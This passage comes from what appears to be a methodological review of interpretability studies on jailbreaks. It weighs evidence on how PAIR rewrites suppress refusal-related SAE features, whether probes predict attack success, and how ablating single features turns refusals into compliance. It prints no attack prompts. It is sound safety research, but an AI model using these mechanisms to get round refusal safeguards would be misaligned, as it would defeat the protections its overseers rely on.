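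Klerings and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to detect harm from the models' activations on commands. In the three models they describe in most detail, its accuracy was around 70% for every form of request. They conclude that the models still detect the harm and that something else prevents the refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, they found an SAE feature for commands that also affects refusal, so refusal in that model seems to depend on both harmful content and phrasing as a command. If so, a piracy feature could be fully active and the model could still answer because the request isn't phrased as a command.

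However, an accuracy of 70% is modest when guessing would give 50%. The classifier misclassifies many prompts in every form, and even if its average accuracy is stable, these could include a large share of the prompts that the models answer. Comparing the classifier's scores on refused and answered requests within each form would be a more direct test.

### Features held down by other features

A feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it, or because other features keep it below its threshold. Swain and Dutta argue that jailbreaks can work in the second way. A fictional framing, for example, might activate story features that suppress a feature needed for refusal.

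They measure two quantities for a feature $f$. Its drive $\alpha_f$ is the match between its encoder direction $e_f$ and the average residual stream over the prompt, $\bar x$. Its suppression $\gamma_f$ adds up the inhibition from every active feature $s$ with a negative link to it:

$$\alpha_f = e_f \cdot \bar x, \qquad \gamma_f = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\,\bar a_s, \qquad w_{s \to f} = d_s \cdot e_f < 0$$

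Here $d_s$ is the direction that the inhibiting feature writes, and $\bar a_s$ is its average activation. The calculation leaves out very weak links. Suppose two story features have activations of 8 and 10 and links of −0.5 and −0.2 to a piracy feature. The suppression is $0.5 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. If everything else in the prompt contributes 9 and the threshold is 5, the piracy feature would be active without the story features. With them, its input drops to $9 - 6 = 3$, so it stays inactive.

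The example also shows a weakness in the definition of drive, which overlaps with suppression. The residual stream already includes the story features' contributions, so the measured drive is 3, not 9. Adding up the positive contributions separately would better indicate whether a silent feature would otherwise have been active.

The Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP) score combines drive and suppression with $SC_f$, the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers ablate the feature:

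$$\text{CAP}_f = z_\alpha(f) \times z_\gamma(f) \times SC_f$$

The $z$ terms express drive and suppression as standard deviations above or below the average for features whose ablation changed at least one refusal. For the top feature in Qwen3-8B, the score is $1.42 \times 1.20 \times 0.499 = 0.85$. Swain and Dutta intend the score to be high only if all three terms are high, but a feature with $z$ values of −1.42 and −1.20 would get the same score because the product of two negatives is positive. A high CAP score therefore doesn't guarantee strong drive or suppression, and researchers should check the terms separately.

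Swain and Dutta studied real attacks using PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. In each of three chat models, they compared ten features between the refused request and the successful rewrite.

| Model | Fell, suppression up | Fell, suppression down | Rose, suppression up | Rose, suppression down | Range of changes in activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
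| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −80% to +16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | −33% to +18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 | −60% to +16% |

Of the 30 features, 20 became less active, and suppression increased for 19 of those. In each model, the feature with the highest CAP score had the largest drop in activation. In Qwen3-1.7B, that feature's activation fell from 59.6 to 11.9 while its suppression quadrupled.

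The ten features that rose are just as relevant to prediction. Ablating one of them, in Gemma-3-4B, turned 82.5% of refusals into compliance, the largest effect of any feature in that model. Yet its activation was 16% higher on the successful attacks than on the refused requests. Refusal can therefore depend on a feature, and the model can still comply when that feature is more active than usual.

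Results were more mixed in Gemma-2-2B, a base model. Suppression rose at least threefold for all ten features tested, but only three became less active, so rising suppression alone was a poor predictor of whether a feature would weaken. One of those three, associated with requests for confidential information, fell from 92.4 to 12.9. The broadest feature, which covers nearly every category of harm, rose from 1.3 to 24.3. Swain and Dutta attribute such rises in activity to the longer prompts and to the base model's tendency to continue text instead of following instructions.

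Two design choices could exaggerate the drops. For each feature, the researchers started with the refused prompts on which it was most active. Some of those high values will be partly due to chance details of wording, so almost any rewrite would tend to lower them. The researchers also averaged activation over the whole prompt. If a rewrite triples a prompt's length without changing the feature's total activation, the average falls by two-thirds. Longer prompts can't easily explain the increases in suppression, though, because suppression also uses averages.

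The comparison also lacks failed attacks, which PAIR routinely produces because it tries rewrites until one works. If suppression rose as much on the last failed rewrite as on the successful one, the increase would indicate that the prompt had been rewritten, not that the attack had succeeded.

### When a silent feature is a warning

Whether an inactive piracy feature is reassuring depends on which prompts a researcher considers. In an invented example, a model receives 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful.

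| Prompts | Feature silent | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 9,800 | 100 |
| Harmful, refused | 20 | 40 |
| Harmful, attack succeeded | 30 | 10 |

Across all prompts, successful attacks are rarer when the feature is inactive (30 of 9,850 prompts, or 0.3%) than when it is active (10 of 150, or 6.7%). Among harmful prompts, the relationship reverses, and attacks succeed on 60% of prompts when the feature is inactive (30 of 50) and 20% when it is active (10 of 50). An inactive feature suggests that a prompt is harmless, but if the prompt is known to be harmful, an inactive feature suggests that the model will comply.

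The reversal depends on attacks suppressing the feature, as some did in Gemma. Successful attacks barely changed the harm features in Llama, so there might be no reversal in that model.

Measuring suppression might help to show whether the piracy feature's inactivity on a prompt is harmless or dangerous. A researcher could collect successful PAIR rewrites, failed rewrites of the same requests, and harmless requests with the same fictional or technical framing, all of similar length. For prompts on which the feature is inactive, the researcher would then compare the positive contributions to it and the inhibition it receives. Strong positive contributions cancelled out by inhibition would be a warning sign if they were more common in successful attacks than in the other two groups. If harmless stories showed the same pattern, the pattern would indicate only that a prompt was fictional.

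## Testing prediction against simpler probes

If successful attacks weaken a piracy feature more than failed ones do, its activation should help predict which attacks will succeed. To be worth using, it also has to predict them better than simpler methods do. One such method is a dense probe, which is trained on the model's raw activations, takes little compute and needs no SAE. Which attack someone used may also be a good predictor on its own.

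### What a fair test needs

A test of the outcome claim should include only harmful requests, some that the model refuses and some that it answers. Many jailbreak detectors address a different problem. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) trains classifiers to separate jailbreak prompts from benign ones, but this doesn't help predict which jailbreaks will work.

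The test should also hold out whole attack families, meaning that the probe never sees them in training. Suppose one attack succeeds 80% of the time and another 20%, and the data contain equal numbers of each. A probe that only recognises the attack, and gives the first a higher score than the second, has an AUROC of

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.80$$

The first term is the probability that a random success comes from the first attack and a random failure from the second. The second term counts ties as half. Within either attack, the same probe has an AUROC of 0.5, so it can't predict which attempts will succeed. Testing it on an attack left out of training would expose this weakness.

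A researcher should then compare the piracy feature with several baselines on the same prompts.

| Baseline | What to conclude if it predicts as well as the piracy feature |
|---|---|
| The name of the attack | The feature may only identify the attack |
| A dense probe | Prediction doesn't require an SAE |
| A probe on random features that are active about as often | The subject of the feature doesn't matter |
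| Projection onto the refusal direction | The feature may add nothing to a measure of refusal |

The outcome labels also need checking. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report that attacks in low-resource languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when scored by keyword matching but 2.7% when scored by a judge model.

### Predicting success from raw activations

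Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used a similar design, but without SAE features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five open models. They count 10,800 attempts, 300 more than 35 × 300, perhaps because they also included the requests without an attack. The HarmBench classifier labelled the replies.

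The probes had no access to the reply because they used only the activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers. The data contained equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Success rate of the median attack | Success rate of the best attack | Probe accuracy on known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | At least 70% |
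| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Over 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | Over 90% | Over 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | Over 60% | At least 70% |

These accuracies may partly reflect shortcuts. Success rates varied widely between attacks, so recognising the attack would have helped a probe predict whether it succeeded. The random split probably also put the same request, under different attacks, in both the training and test data, so a probe could have learned which requests a model tends to answer.

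To test whether probes transfer to new attacks, Kirch and colleagues took the ten most successful attacks for each model and trained ten probes, each with a different attack left out. Mean accuracy on the left-out attack was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Non-linear probes had the same problem. The exception was Ministral, which the paper describes as having no safety fine-tuning. The poor results are striking because a probe can still learn which requests are easy when one attack is left out.

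Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt, though they accept that there might be a universal feature their probes can't detect. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off between predicted success and failure. A probe could correctly rank the attempts that use a new attack but still score about 50% because it puts nearly all of them on the same side of the cut-off. An AUROC for each new attack would show whether this happened.

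Some of the test sets must also have been small. The best attack on Llama 3.2 3B worked on 14% of 300 requests, or about 42. A balanced test set for that attack could contain at most 84 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The other attacks on that model had fewer successes.

A piracy feature has the same problem transferring between types of attack. If attacks that rewrite the request reduce its activation but role-play attacks don't, a cut-off chosen on rewriting attacks will miss successful role-play attacks.

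### Detecting harmful intent under new jailbreaks

SAE features have also mostly done worse than dense probes at the easier task of detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*. They had expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

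The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent from the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, and the training data included four jailbreaks. The 3,850 test prompts came from different datasets and included two new jailbreaks. Some test prompts were harmless tasks involving harmful text, such as listing synonyms for its key words. A harmful request kept the label "harmful" even if the jailbreak worked, so the probes had to detect harm rather than predict the model's response.

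The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on prompts similar to the training data and 0.999 on new prompts. Probes that used a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a sparse probe did nearly as well as the dense one on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar prompts, these probes scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations. On new prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned ones. With the original SAEs, the probe would misorder about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless new prompts, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. The part of the activations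 that the SAEs failed to reconstruct must therefore have contained useful information about harm.

SAE features helped the researchers check the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental patterns.

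In a comment on the post, Sam Marks disputed what the result implies about SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE decomposed the activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few of its features might not generalise better than a dense probe. On this view, the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers that rely on a few concepts generalise well. The objection is reasonable, so the result is only weak evidence against the existence of a meaningful harm feature. But the dense probe is still the better choice for someone who only wants to detect harmful requests.

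Another commenter in the same discussion suggested predicting whether the model would refuse instead of whether the prompt was harmful. That would be closer to testing whether the features predict jailbreaks, and features that affect refusal might perform better on that task.

### Comparisons on other tasks

Dense probes also tend to do better on tasks unrelated to safety. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as identifying front-page headlines or an athlete's sport. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

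They tested whether adding SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard probing methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data, then measured its score on separate test data. This avoids giving SAEs credit for a lucky test result. SAE probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, but making them available slightly lowered the average test score.

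Kantamneni and colleagues then tested conditions in which a few meaningful features might have helped more. SAE probes gave no meaningful benefit on average when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare or when some of the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks, they also changed the language, names or style of the test prompts, and the SAE probes often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression on raw activations.

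*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar gap for attacks on language models. On datasets excluded entirely from training, dense probes had an AUROC of 0.912 and SAE probes had 0.838. Poor labels alone can't explain such gaps, because *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found one on artificial data with known features. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974 for its dense probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE.

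SAE probes outperformed probes on raw activations in a commercial application. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system for finding names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The SAE probes found more of the personal data in real messages than the raw-activation probes did, and their performance fell less between synthetic and real data.

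Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, was surprised by the result and suggests several explanations. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than the shifts in earlier studies. The SAE had only eight times as many features as the activations had dimensions, so it may have split concepts into narrow features less often. The probes also classified individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and many messages were in Japanese. On English data alone, the SAE probes did no better than the raw-activation probes.

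The result is good evidence that dense probes don't always generalise better, but it has limited relevance to jailbreaks. A phone number is usually visible in a few tokens, while a jailbreak's success can depend on how the whole prompt affects the model. Most jailbreak experiments in this field are also in English, the one setting where Goodfire's SAE probes had no advantage.

SAE features may be more useful when a researcher has no examples of harmful prompts for training. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a method that is trained only on safe data and flags unusual prompts. Switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the method's average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. This is a large improvement, but the score is still far below that of the supervised dense probe in the DeepMind experiment.

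### When the right answer is "harmless"

Yeo and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict DeepMind's. They trained a dense probe and a sparse probe, which used only the refusal features, to separate openly harmful requests from harmless ones. On disguised harmful requests, the sparse probe scored 0.85 for Gemma and 0.66 for Llama, while the dense probe scored 0.52 and 0.03.

However, these disguised requests were all successful attacks, and Yeo and colleagues counted a probe as correct if it classified them as harmless. They wanted to know whether a probe could detect that the model would not refuse. The results are easier to compare with DeepMind's as the share of prompts that each probe classified as harmful:

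| Model | Probe | Openly harmful requests | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Dense | 85% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random features | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Dense | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random features | 99% | 99% |

The dense probe on Llama therefore classified 97% of the disguised requests as harmful. Yeo and colleagues treat this as a failure, but it would have been a success in DeepMind's experiment. In both models, the dense probe detected harm under attack better than the sparse probe did, which agrees with DeepMind's result. The sparse probe's output fell when the model stopped refusing, as we would expect, because its features were chosen for their effect on refusal.

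A probe's score on successful attacks alone can be misleading. On Gemma, the probe on random features classified everything as harmless, so it scored a perfect 1.0 on the attacks and 0 on the open requests. On Llama it did nearly the reverse. The sparse probe was the only one with good scores on both groups in both models, so it measured something that differed between the two groups.

That result could still reflect the disguise rather than whether the attack succeeded. The test set contained no disguised requests that the model refused, so a probe that treated every disguised request as harmless would have scored perfectly on this half of the test. In Yeo and colleagues' other experiment, failed attacks weakened the refusal features much less than successful ones did, so the sparse probe might classify most failed attacks as harmful, but someone would have to test this directly.

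The comparison also favored the sparse probe. Its features came from a search for components that affect refusal, while the dense probe was trained only on harm labels. A dense probe trained on refused and answered requests, or a projection onto the refusal direction, would have been a fairer baseline.

Yeo and colleagues did not train a probe on their harm features, which are closer to a piracy feature. In Llama, successful attacks barely changed these features, so a probe trained on them would probably behave more like the dense probe and still classify the attacks as harmful.

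### The CAP probe

Swain and Dutta tested whether suppressed features could help with prediction. They gave a probe the three parts of the CAP score for each of 50 transcoder features: the feature's drive, the suppression it receives and the share of refusals that depend on it. They compared this probe with others on WildJailbreak prompts.

| Probe input | Gemma-2-2B AUROC | Qwen3-8B AUROC |
|---|---|---|
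| CAP terms for 50 features | 0.788 | 0.719 |
| Activations of the same 50 features | 0.657 | Not given |
| Activations of all active features | 0.668 | 0.421 |
| Projection onto the refusal direction | 0.546 | 0.453 |

The CAP probe scored 0.940 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.771 on Llama-3.2-1B. The comparison with the same 50 features on Gemma shows that the choice of features can't explain the improvement.

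But the probes separated refused harmful prompts from benign ones, with successful jailbreaks left out. A probe could therefore score highly by detecting harm, even if it detected harm equally well in refused and successful attacks. Swain and Dutta could test the claim about outcomes by training the same probe to separate the 31,663 prompts their judge labelled as refused by Qwen3-8B from the 20,154 it labelled as successful jailbreaks.

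The table also lacks a dense probe on the residual stream. The "raw activations" are the activations of transcoder features, which are zero whenever a feature is inactive. Drive isn't subject to this limit, because it compares a feature's encoder direction $e_f$ with the average residual stream $\bar x$ whether or not the feature is active. For features in the same layer, any weighted sum of drives is itself a linear function of the residual stream:

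$$\sum_f w_f\,\alpha_f = \sum_f w_f\,(e_f \cdot \bar x) = \Big(\sum_f w_f\,e_f\Big) \cdot \bar x$$

A dense probe on the averaged residual streams of the same layers could therefore learn anything a linear probe can learn from drive. Drive also had the largest weights in the Gemma probe, averaging 0.255 versus 0.147 for suppression. Much of the improvement over feature activations may come from restoring information that the transcoder's threshold removes. Training one probe on drive alone and another on the full residual stream would show how much suppression adds.

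The third CAP term, the share of refusals that depend on the feature, had almost no weight. It is the same for every prompt, so it can't help separate them, and the AUROC on Gemma stayed at 0.788 without it.

### Why the refusal direction scored near chance

The refusal direction's scores of 0.546 and 0.453 are surprising because it is defined by a difference between harmful and harmless prompts. On the prompts used to calculate it, the average projection must be higher for harmful prompts. With $r = \mu - \nu$, the gap between the two averages is

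$$\frac{r \cdot \mu - r \cdot \nu}{\lVert r \rVert} = \frac{r \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert} = \lVert r \rVert > 0$$

Very skewed projections could still produce an AUROC below 0.5, but it more likely means that the direction transferred poorly to the test prompts and their labels. Reversing the direction's sign would only raise the score on Qwen to 0.547.

WildJailbreak is a hard test for the refusal direction because it includes both disguised harmful requests and harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. These two groups are more alike than plain harmful and harmless instructions. The "benign" label also depends partly on the model's reply, and the judges disagreed most about refusals. Gemma-2-2B may also lack a clear refusal direction because it is a base model, but that can't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, which is a chat model.

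The choice of layer and token may also matter and can be difficult. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* considered candidate directions from 16 layers and 7 token positions in each of 12 models, but in five of the models no candidate passed all the usual checks. A direction from an unsuitable layer or token could score near chance even if a better direction exists.

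The refusal direction has predicted outcomes better in another study. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* found that, in two Llama 2 models, projection onto this direction was related to attack success when the model took on different personas. Rewording a persona changed the projection much less than switching personas did, so the relationship probably doesn't depend on particular words. This result covers one attack and one older model family, but it is a good reason to keep the refusal direction as a baseline despite Swain and Dutta's scores.

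### Predicting which models are vulnerable

Comparing models requires predicting each model's overall attack success rate. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) did this for 79 models in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They used the models' replies instead of their internal features, so the method also works on proprietary models whose activations are not public.

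They sent the same queries to every model and used a separate model to turn each reply into a vector. Models with similar replies were close together in an eight-dimensional map. They predicted a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of its neighbours on the map. They could also combine this prediction with the rate observed on the few queries they had sent to the new model.

Each of 200 trials used 50 models for training and 29 for testing. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve for identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, on which random guessing would score about 0.25. With 50 queries, instead of the 2,622 in a full evaluation, the map alone scored 0.87 and the combined method scored 0.94.

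At 50 queries, however, the combined method gave an average weight of 84% to the success rate measured directly on the new model, so most of the prediction came from trying the attacks. The map mattered most with very few queries, and its weight was 83% with only one. By five queries, the combined method was more accurate than predicting the average success rate of the provider's other models.

The scores of 0.87 and 0.94 also rely on a keyword judge that counted almost any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Helm and colleagues repeated the analysis on a subset of queries with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The two judges' success rates correlated at 0.86 across models, so the models ranked similarly under both, though the verdicts on individual replies may have differed.

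Maps based on replies to harmless queries predicted success rates about as well as those based on a typical harmful category. Replies to harmless queries may reflect how a developer trained a model, and therefore how readily it refuses. A comparison of piracy features across models would need to control for the developer, because models from the same developer could have similar features and similar success rates without one causing the other. The features would also have to predict success rates better than a few test queries do.

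Swain and Dutta compared internal features in only two models. In Gemma-2-2B, setting the most influential of their candidate features to zero turned 81% of refusals into compliance, while the highest figure in Qwen3-8B was 53.8%. Gemma was also easier to jailbreak, with attacks succeeding on 54% of the prompts that the judge counted as harmful, compared with 39% for Qwen. Swain and Dutta suggest that better-aligned models spread refusal across more features, so each one matters less.

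This is plausible, but comparing two models can't establish it. Gemma-2-2B is a smaller base model and Qwen3-8B is a larger chat model, so training or size could explain both differences. Qwen's transcoders also have ten times as many features per layer. If they split a concept into several narrower features, removing one would have a smaller effect even if the two models refused in the same way.

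Swain and Dutta also compare the average effect of ten features in each model, which was 71.6% for Gemma and 35.6% for Qwen. But they chose the ten features with the largest effects in Gemma and the ten with the highest CAP scores in Qwen, which exaggerates the gap. Their other chat models don't fit the pattern well either. The most influential feature accounted for 82.5% of refusals in Gemma-3-4B and 79.1% in Qwen3-1.7B, about the same as in the base model.

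## Testing a feature by ablation

A feature can predict refusals without influencing them, for instance because it only responds to a refusal that is already under way. Ablation tests for influence. A researcher runs the same prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature's activation set to zero, and compares the replies. For a feature with activation $f_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the edited activation is

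$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

In the earlier toy example, the copy-protection feature has an activation of 2.0 and the direction (1, 0, 0), so ablating it turns (2.1, 0.7, 0.9) into (0.1, 0.7, 0.9).

If the model normally refuses a harmful request but helps when the feature is removed, the feature was necessary for that refusal. This result applies only to the prompts tested. It also doesn't make the feature a good predictor of jailbreaks, since the feature may be just as active on harmful requests that the model answers.

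The result also depends on which tokens the researcher edits. Yeo and colleagues edit features at every token, while Swain and Dutta edit them only from the last token of the prompt onwards. Swain and Dutta's method leaves a piracy feature unchanged on the earlier words of the request, and later tokens can still get its information through attention. Their method therefore tests what the feature does just before and during the reply, not whether the model needs it to recognise the subject.

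### Controls

A change in the reply could have several causes besides the loss of the feature's content.

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablate random features that are about as active | Any edit of this size changes the reply |
| Insert the SAE's reconstruction and remove nothing | The reconstruction error changes the reply |
| Measure text prediction and benchmark scores | The edit damages the model in general |
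| Test on prompts that played no part in choosing the feature | The feature only fits the prompts used to find it |

Random features used as a control need to be active because ablating an inactive one changes nothing. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) ablated chosen sets of SAE features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 861 harmful prompts, they also ablated the same number of random active features as in the chosen set. The random ablations produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so the much larger effects of the chosen sets can't come from the number of active features removed.

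Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used a more demanding comparison than random features. They ranked SAE features by how much more active they were on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, separately in the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B. From each list, they combined the decoder vectors of the top 64 features into the closest possible match to the refusal direction, then removed that combined direction from the chat model. The share of safe replies fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's. Both lists favour features that respond to harmful text, so responding to such text isn't enough to give a feature a large effect on refusal. However, the chat model's combination was also closer to the refusal direction (a cosine of 0.51, against 0.34), which may explain much of the difference.

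The SAE's reconstruction can change a model's behaviour by itself. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced activations with their reconstructions and removed no features. In Gemma 2 9B, adversarial suffixes found on the original model worked on 77.3% of requests. They worked on 0.9% with an SAE at layer 5 and on 51.4% with one at layer 35. The reconstruction could also weaken refusal. On harmful requests without a suffix, the success rate rose to 12.2% with the layer-5 SAE in Gemma and to 23.9% with a layer-27 SAE in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher who ablated a feature at one of those layers could easily mistake compliance caused by the reconstruction for an effect of the ablation. Adding back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, as Prakash and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

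General damage is harder to avoid. When Yeo and colleagues altered their chosen features in Llama, accuracy on school maths hardly changed (83.7% to 84.2%), but accuracy on a multiple-choice reasoning test fell from 81.7% to 77.6%. Prakash and colleagues ablated larger sets of features, which did more harm. Llama's average prediction loss on varied text rose from 2.46 to 3.35, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by a factor of about 2.4 ($e^{0.89}$). Removing the refusal direction instead left the loss at 2.46. Prakash and colleagues call the increase from ablating features slight, which is fair for Gemma (3.40 to 3.55) but not for Llama.

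Neither study tested its main ablations on new prompts. Yeo and colleagues chose features separately for each prompt because they wanted to explain refusals rather than find features that generalise. Swain and Dutta did better by repeating their whole search on HarmBench. In Gemma-3-4B, 33 of the 39 features that affected refusal on HarmBench had also done so on WildJailbreak. The overlap was 15 of 21 in Qwen3-1.7B and 31 of 43 in Llama-3.2-1B. For the six shared features with published figures from both collections, the share of refusals undone differed by less than nine percentage points between the two.

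### Features shared across harms and features specific to one

Yeo and colleagues compared the effects of their refusal features, which are shared across all seven categories of harmful request, and their harm features, which are specific to some categories. In each test, they altered one group while holding the other at its original values. They scaled the altered activations to negative values, which removed each feature's contribution and also subtracted its direction from the residual stream. This probably exaggerates how much the model normally relies on each feature.

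Altering the shared features undid refusal far more often in every category. We would expect them to do better than features taken from another category, since a feature had to matter in every category to count as shared. But they also did better than the features specific to the category being tested, which did almost nothing in Llama when altered alone. The number of features can't explain this, because at most half of each list was shared (10 of 20 features in Llama and 7 of 20 in Gemma).

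This evidence suggests that a piracy or drugs feature has little to do with refusal, but a second experiment suggests the opposite. Yeo and colleagues again reduced the harm features, but this time let the refusal features change. They measured how much the refusal features fell at the special tokens that end the prompt, and how much the probability of opening the reply with "I" fell.

| Model | Features reduced | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
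|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Reducing the harm features cut the activation of the refusal features by about half in both models. The two results are consistent if harm features act mainly by activating refusal features. Suppose the refusal features have a total activation of 10, half of which depends on the harm features, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 6. Removing the harm features lowers the total to 5, so the model complies. If the researcher holds the refusal features at 10, the model still refuses. The first experiment held them fixed, which blocked the main way harm features could affect refusal. In Gemma, where the specific features had more effect on their own, some of their influence probably bypasses the refusal features.

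The random sets in this experiment were 100 times larger than the harm sets but were not matched to them for activity. The Gemma SAEs that Prakash and colleagues used have about 65,000 features per layer, of which between 42 and 77 are active at a time, or roughly one in a thousand. If Yeo and colleagues' SAEs were similarly sparse, 1,300 random features would include only one or two active ones at a typical token. The 13 harm features could easily have been more active, so part of the difference in results may come from the size of the edit.

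The second experiment also doesn't measure whether the model complies. A drop of one half in the refusal features may or may not make it comply, and a model can refuse without starting its reply with "I". A more direct test would reduce the harm features, let everything else vary, and count how many requests the model helps with.

### Minimal sets and backup features

Prakash and colleagues looked for a small set of features whose removal undoes refusal on a given prompt. They started with the features closest to the refusal direction and added more until ablating them made the model comply. They then discarded blocks of features that had little effect on the probability of "I". The search is greedy, so it may not find the smallest possible set. Ablating the resulting sets jailbroke Llama on 70% of the prompts and Gemma on 33%.

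Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. When Prakash and colleagues grouped the 110 Llama features by label, only seven were about harm, violence or safety, while 22 were about punctuation and 59 fitted no common theme. Some of these labels may be poor, and some of the features may matter only because removing them disrupts the text. Either way, searching the labels for crime would miss most of the features this method finds.

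Many of the features in these sets (77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma) were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. Leaving these out of the ablation reduced the number of jailbreaks from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating an inactive feature should have no effect. Prakash and colleagues conclude that removing the active features lets the inactive ones switch on and take over their role, which researchers call the hydra effect.

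In Llama, 74% of these backup features became active on special tokens, almost always the one that opens every text. This makes it doubtful that they are backups for recognising harm. The opening token comes before the request, and attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so activations there can't depend on the request. A feature that becomes active there must be responding to the ablation itself, which would activate it on a harmless prompt too. Yeo and colleagues leave this token out of their analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative. Gemma's backup features became active on a wider range of tokens, with only 16% of the activity on the opening one, so some of them may respond to the request.

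Backup features make it hard to learn anything from an ablation that has no effect. Suppose a piracy feature normally triggers refusal, and a fraud feature does so only when the piracy feature is missing. The model would then still refuse after the piracy feature was ablated, even though that feature normally triggers refusal.

| Ablated | Piracy feature | Fraud feature | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
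| Nothing | Active | Inactive | Refusal |
| Piracy | Removed | Becomes active | Refusal |
| Fraud | Active | Removed | Refusal |
| Both | Removed | Removed | Help |

Either ablation alone would make the feature look irrelevant. The same can happen without any feature switching on if the SAE has split piracy into several features, any one of which is enough for a refusal.

A researcher who finds no effect should therefore record which features become more active after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those features held at their original values. If the model now complies, the piracy feature was contributing to the refusal and the other features had compensated for its loss. Measuring the refusal features directly also helps, since their activity may fall without changing the reply, as does confirming that ablating a known refusal feature reduces refusals in the same setup. If that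 control works, but ablating the piracy feature changes neither the reply nor the refusal features even with the other features held fixed, the piracy feature probably isn't involved in refusing those prompts.

### Ablating one feature at a time

Removing a single feature sometimes has a large effect, despite possible backups. Swain and Dutta tested 50 transcoder features in each of five models, choosing those that were consistently more active on refused requests than on benign ones. They ablated each feature on up to 100 refused requests that activated it, and their judge model labelled the new replies.

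| Model | Features that undid at least one refusal | Largest share of refusals undone by one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B (base) | 47 of 50 (94%) | 81.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (base) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50 of 50 (100%) | 79.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 39 of 50 (78%) | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 of 50 (84%) | 53.8% |

Swain and Dutta call a feature causally validated if ablating it undoes at least one refusal. This is a very low bar. If chance changes and judging errors turned 1.5% of refusals into apparent compliance, independently for each prompt, a feature with no real role would pass the test on 100 prompts 78% of the time:

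$$1 - 0.985^{100} \approx 0.78$$

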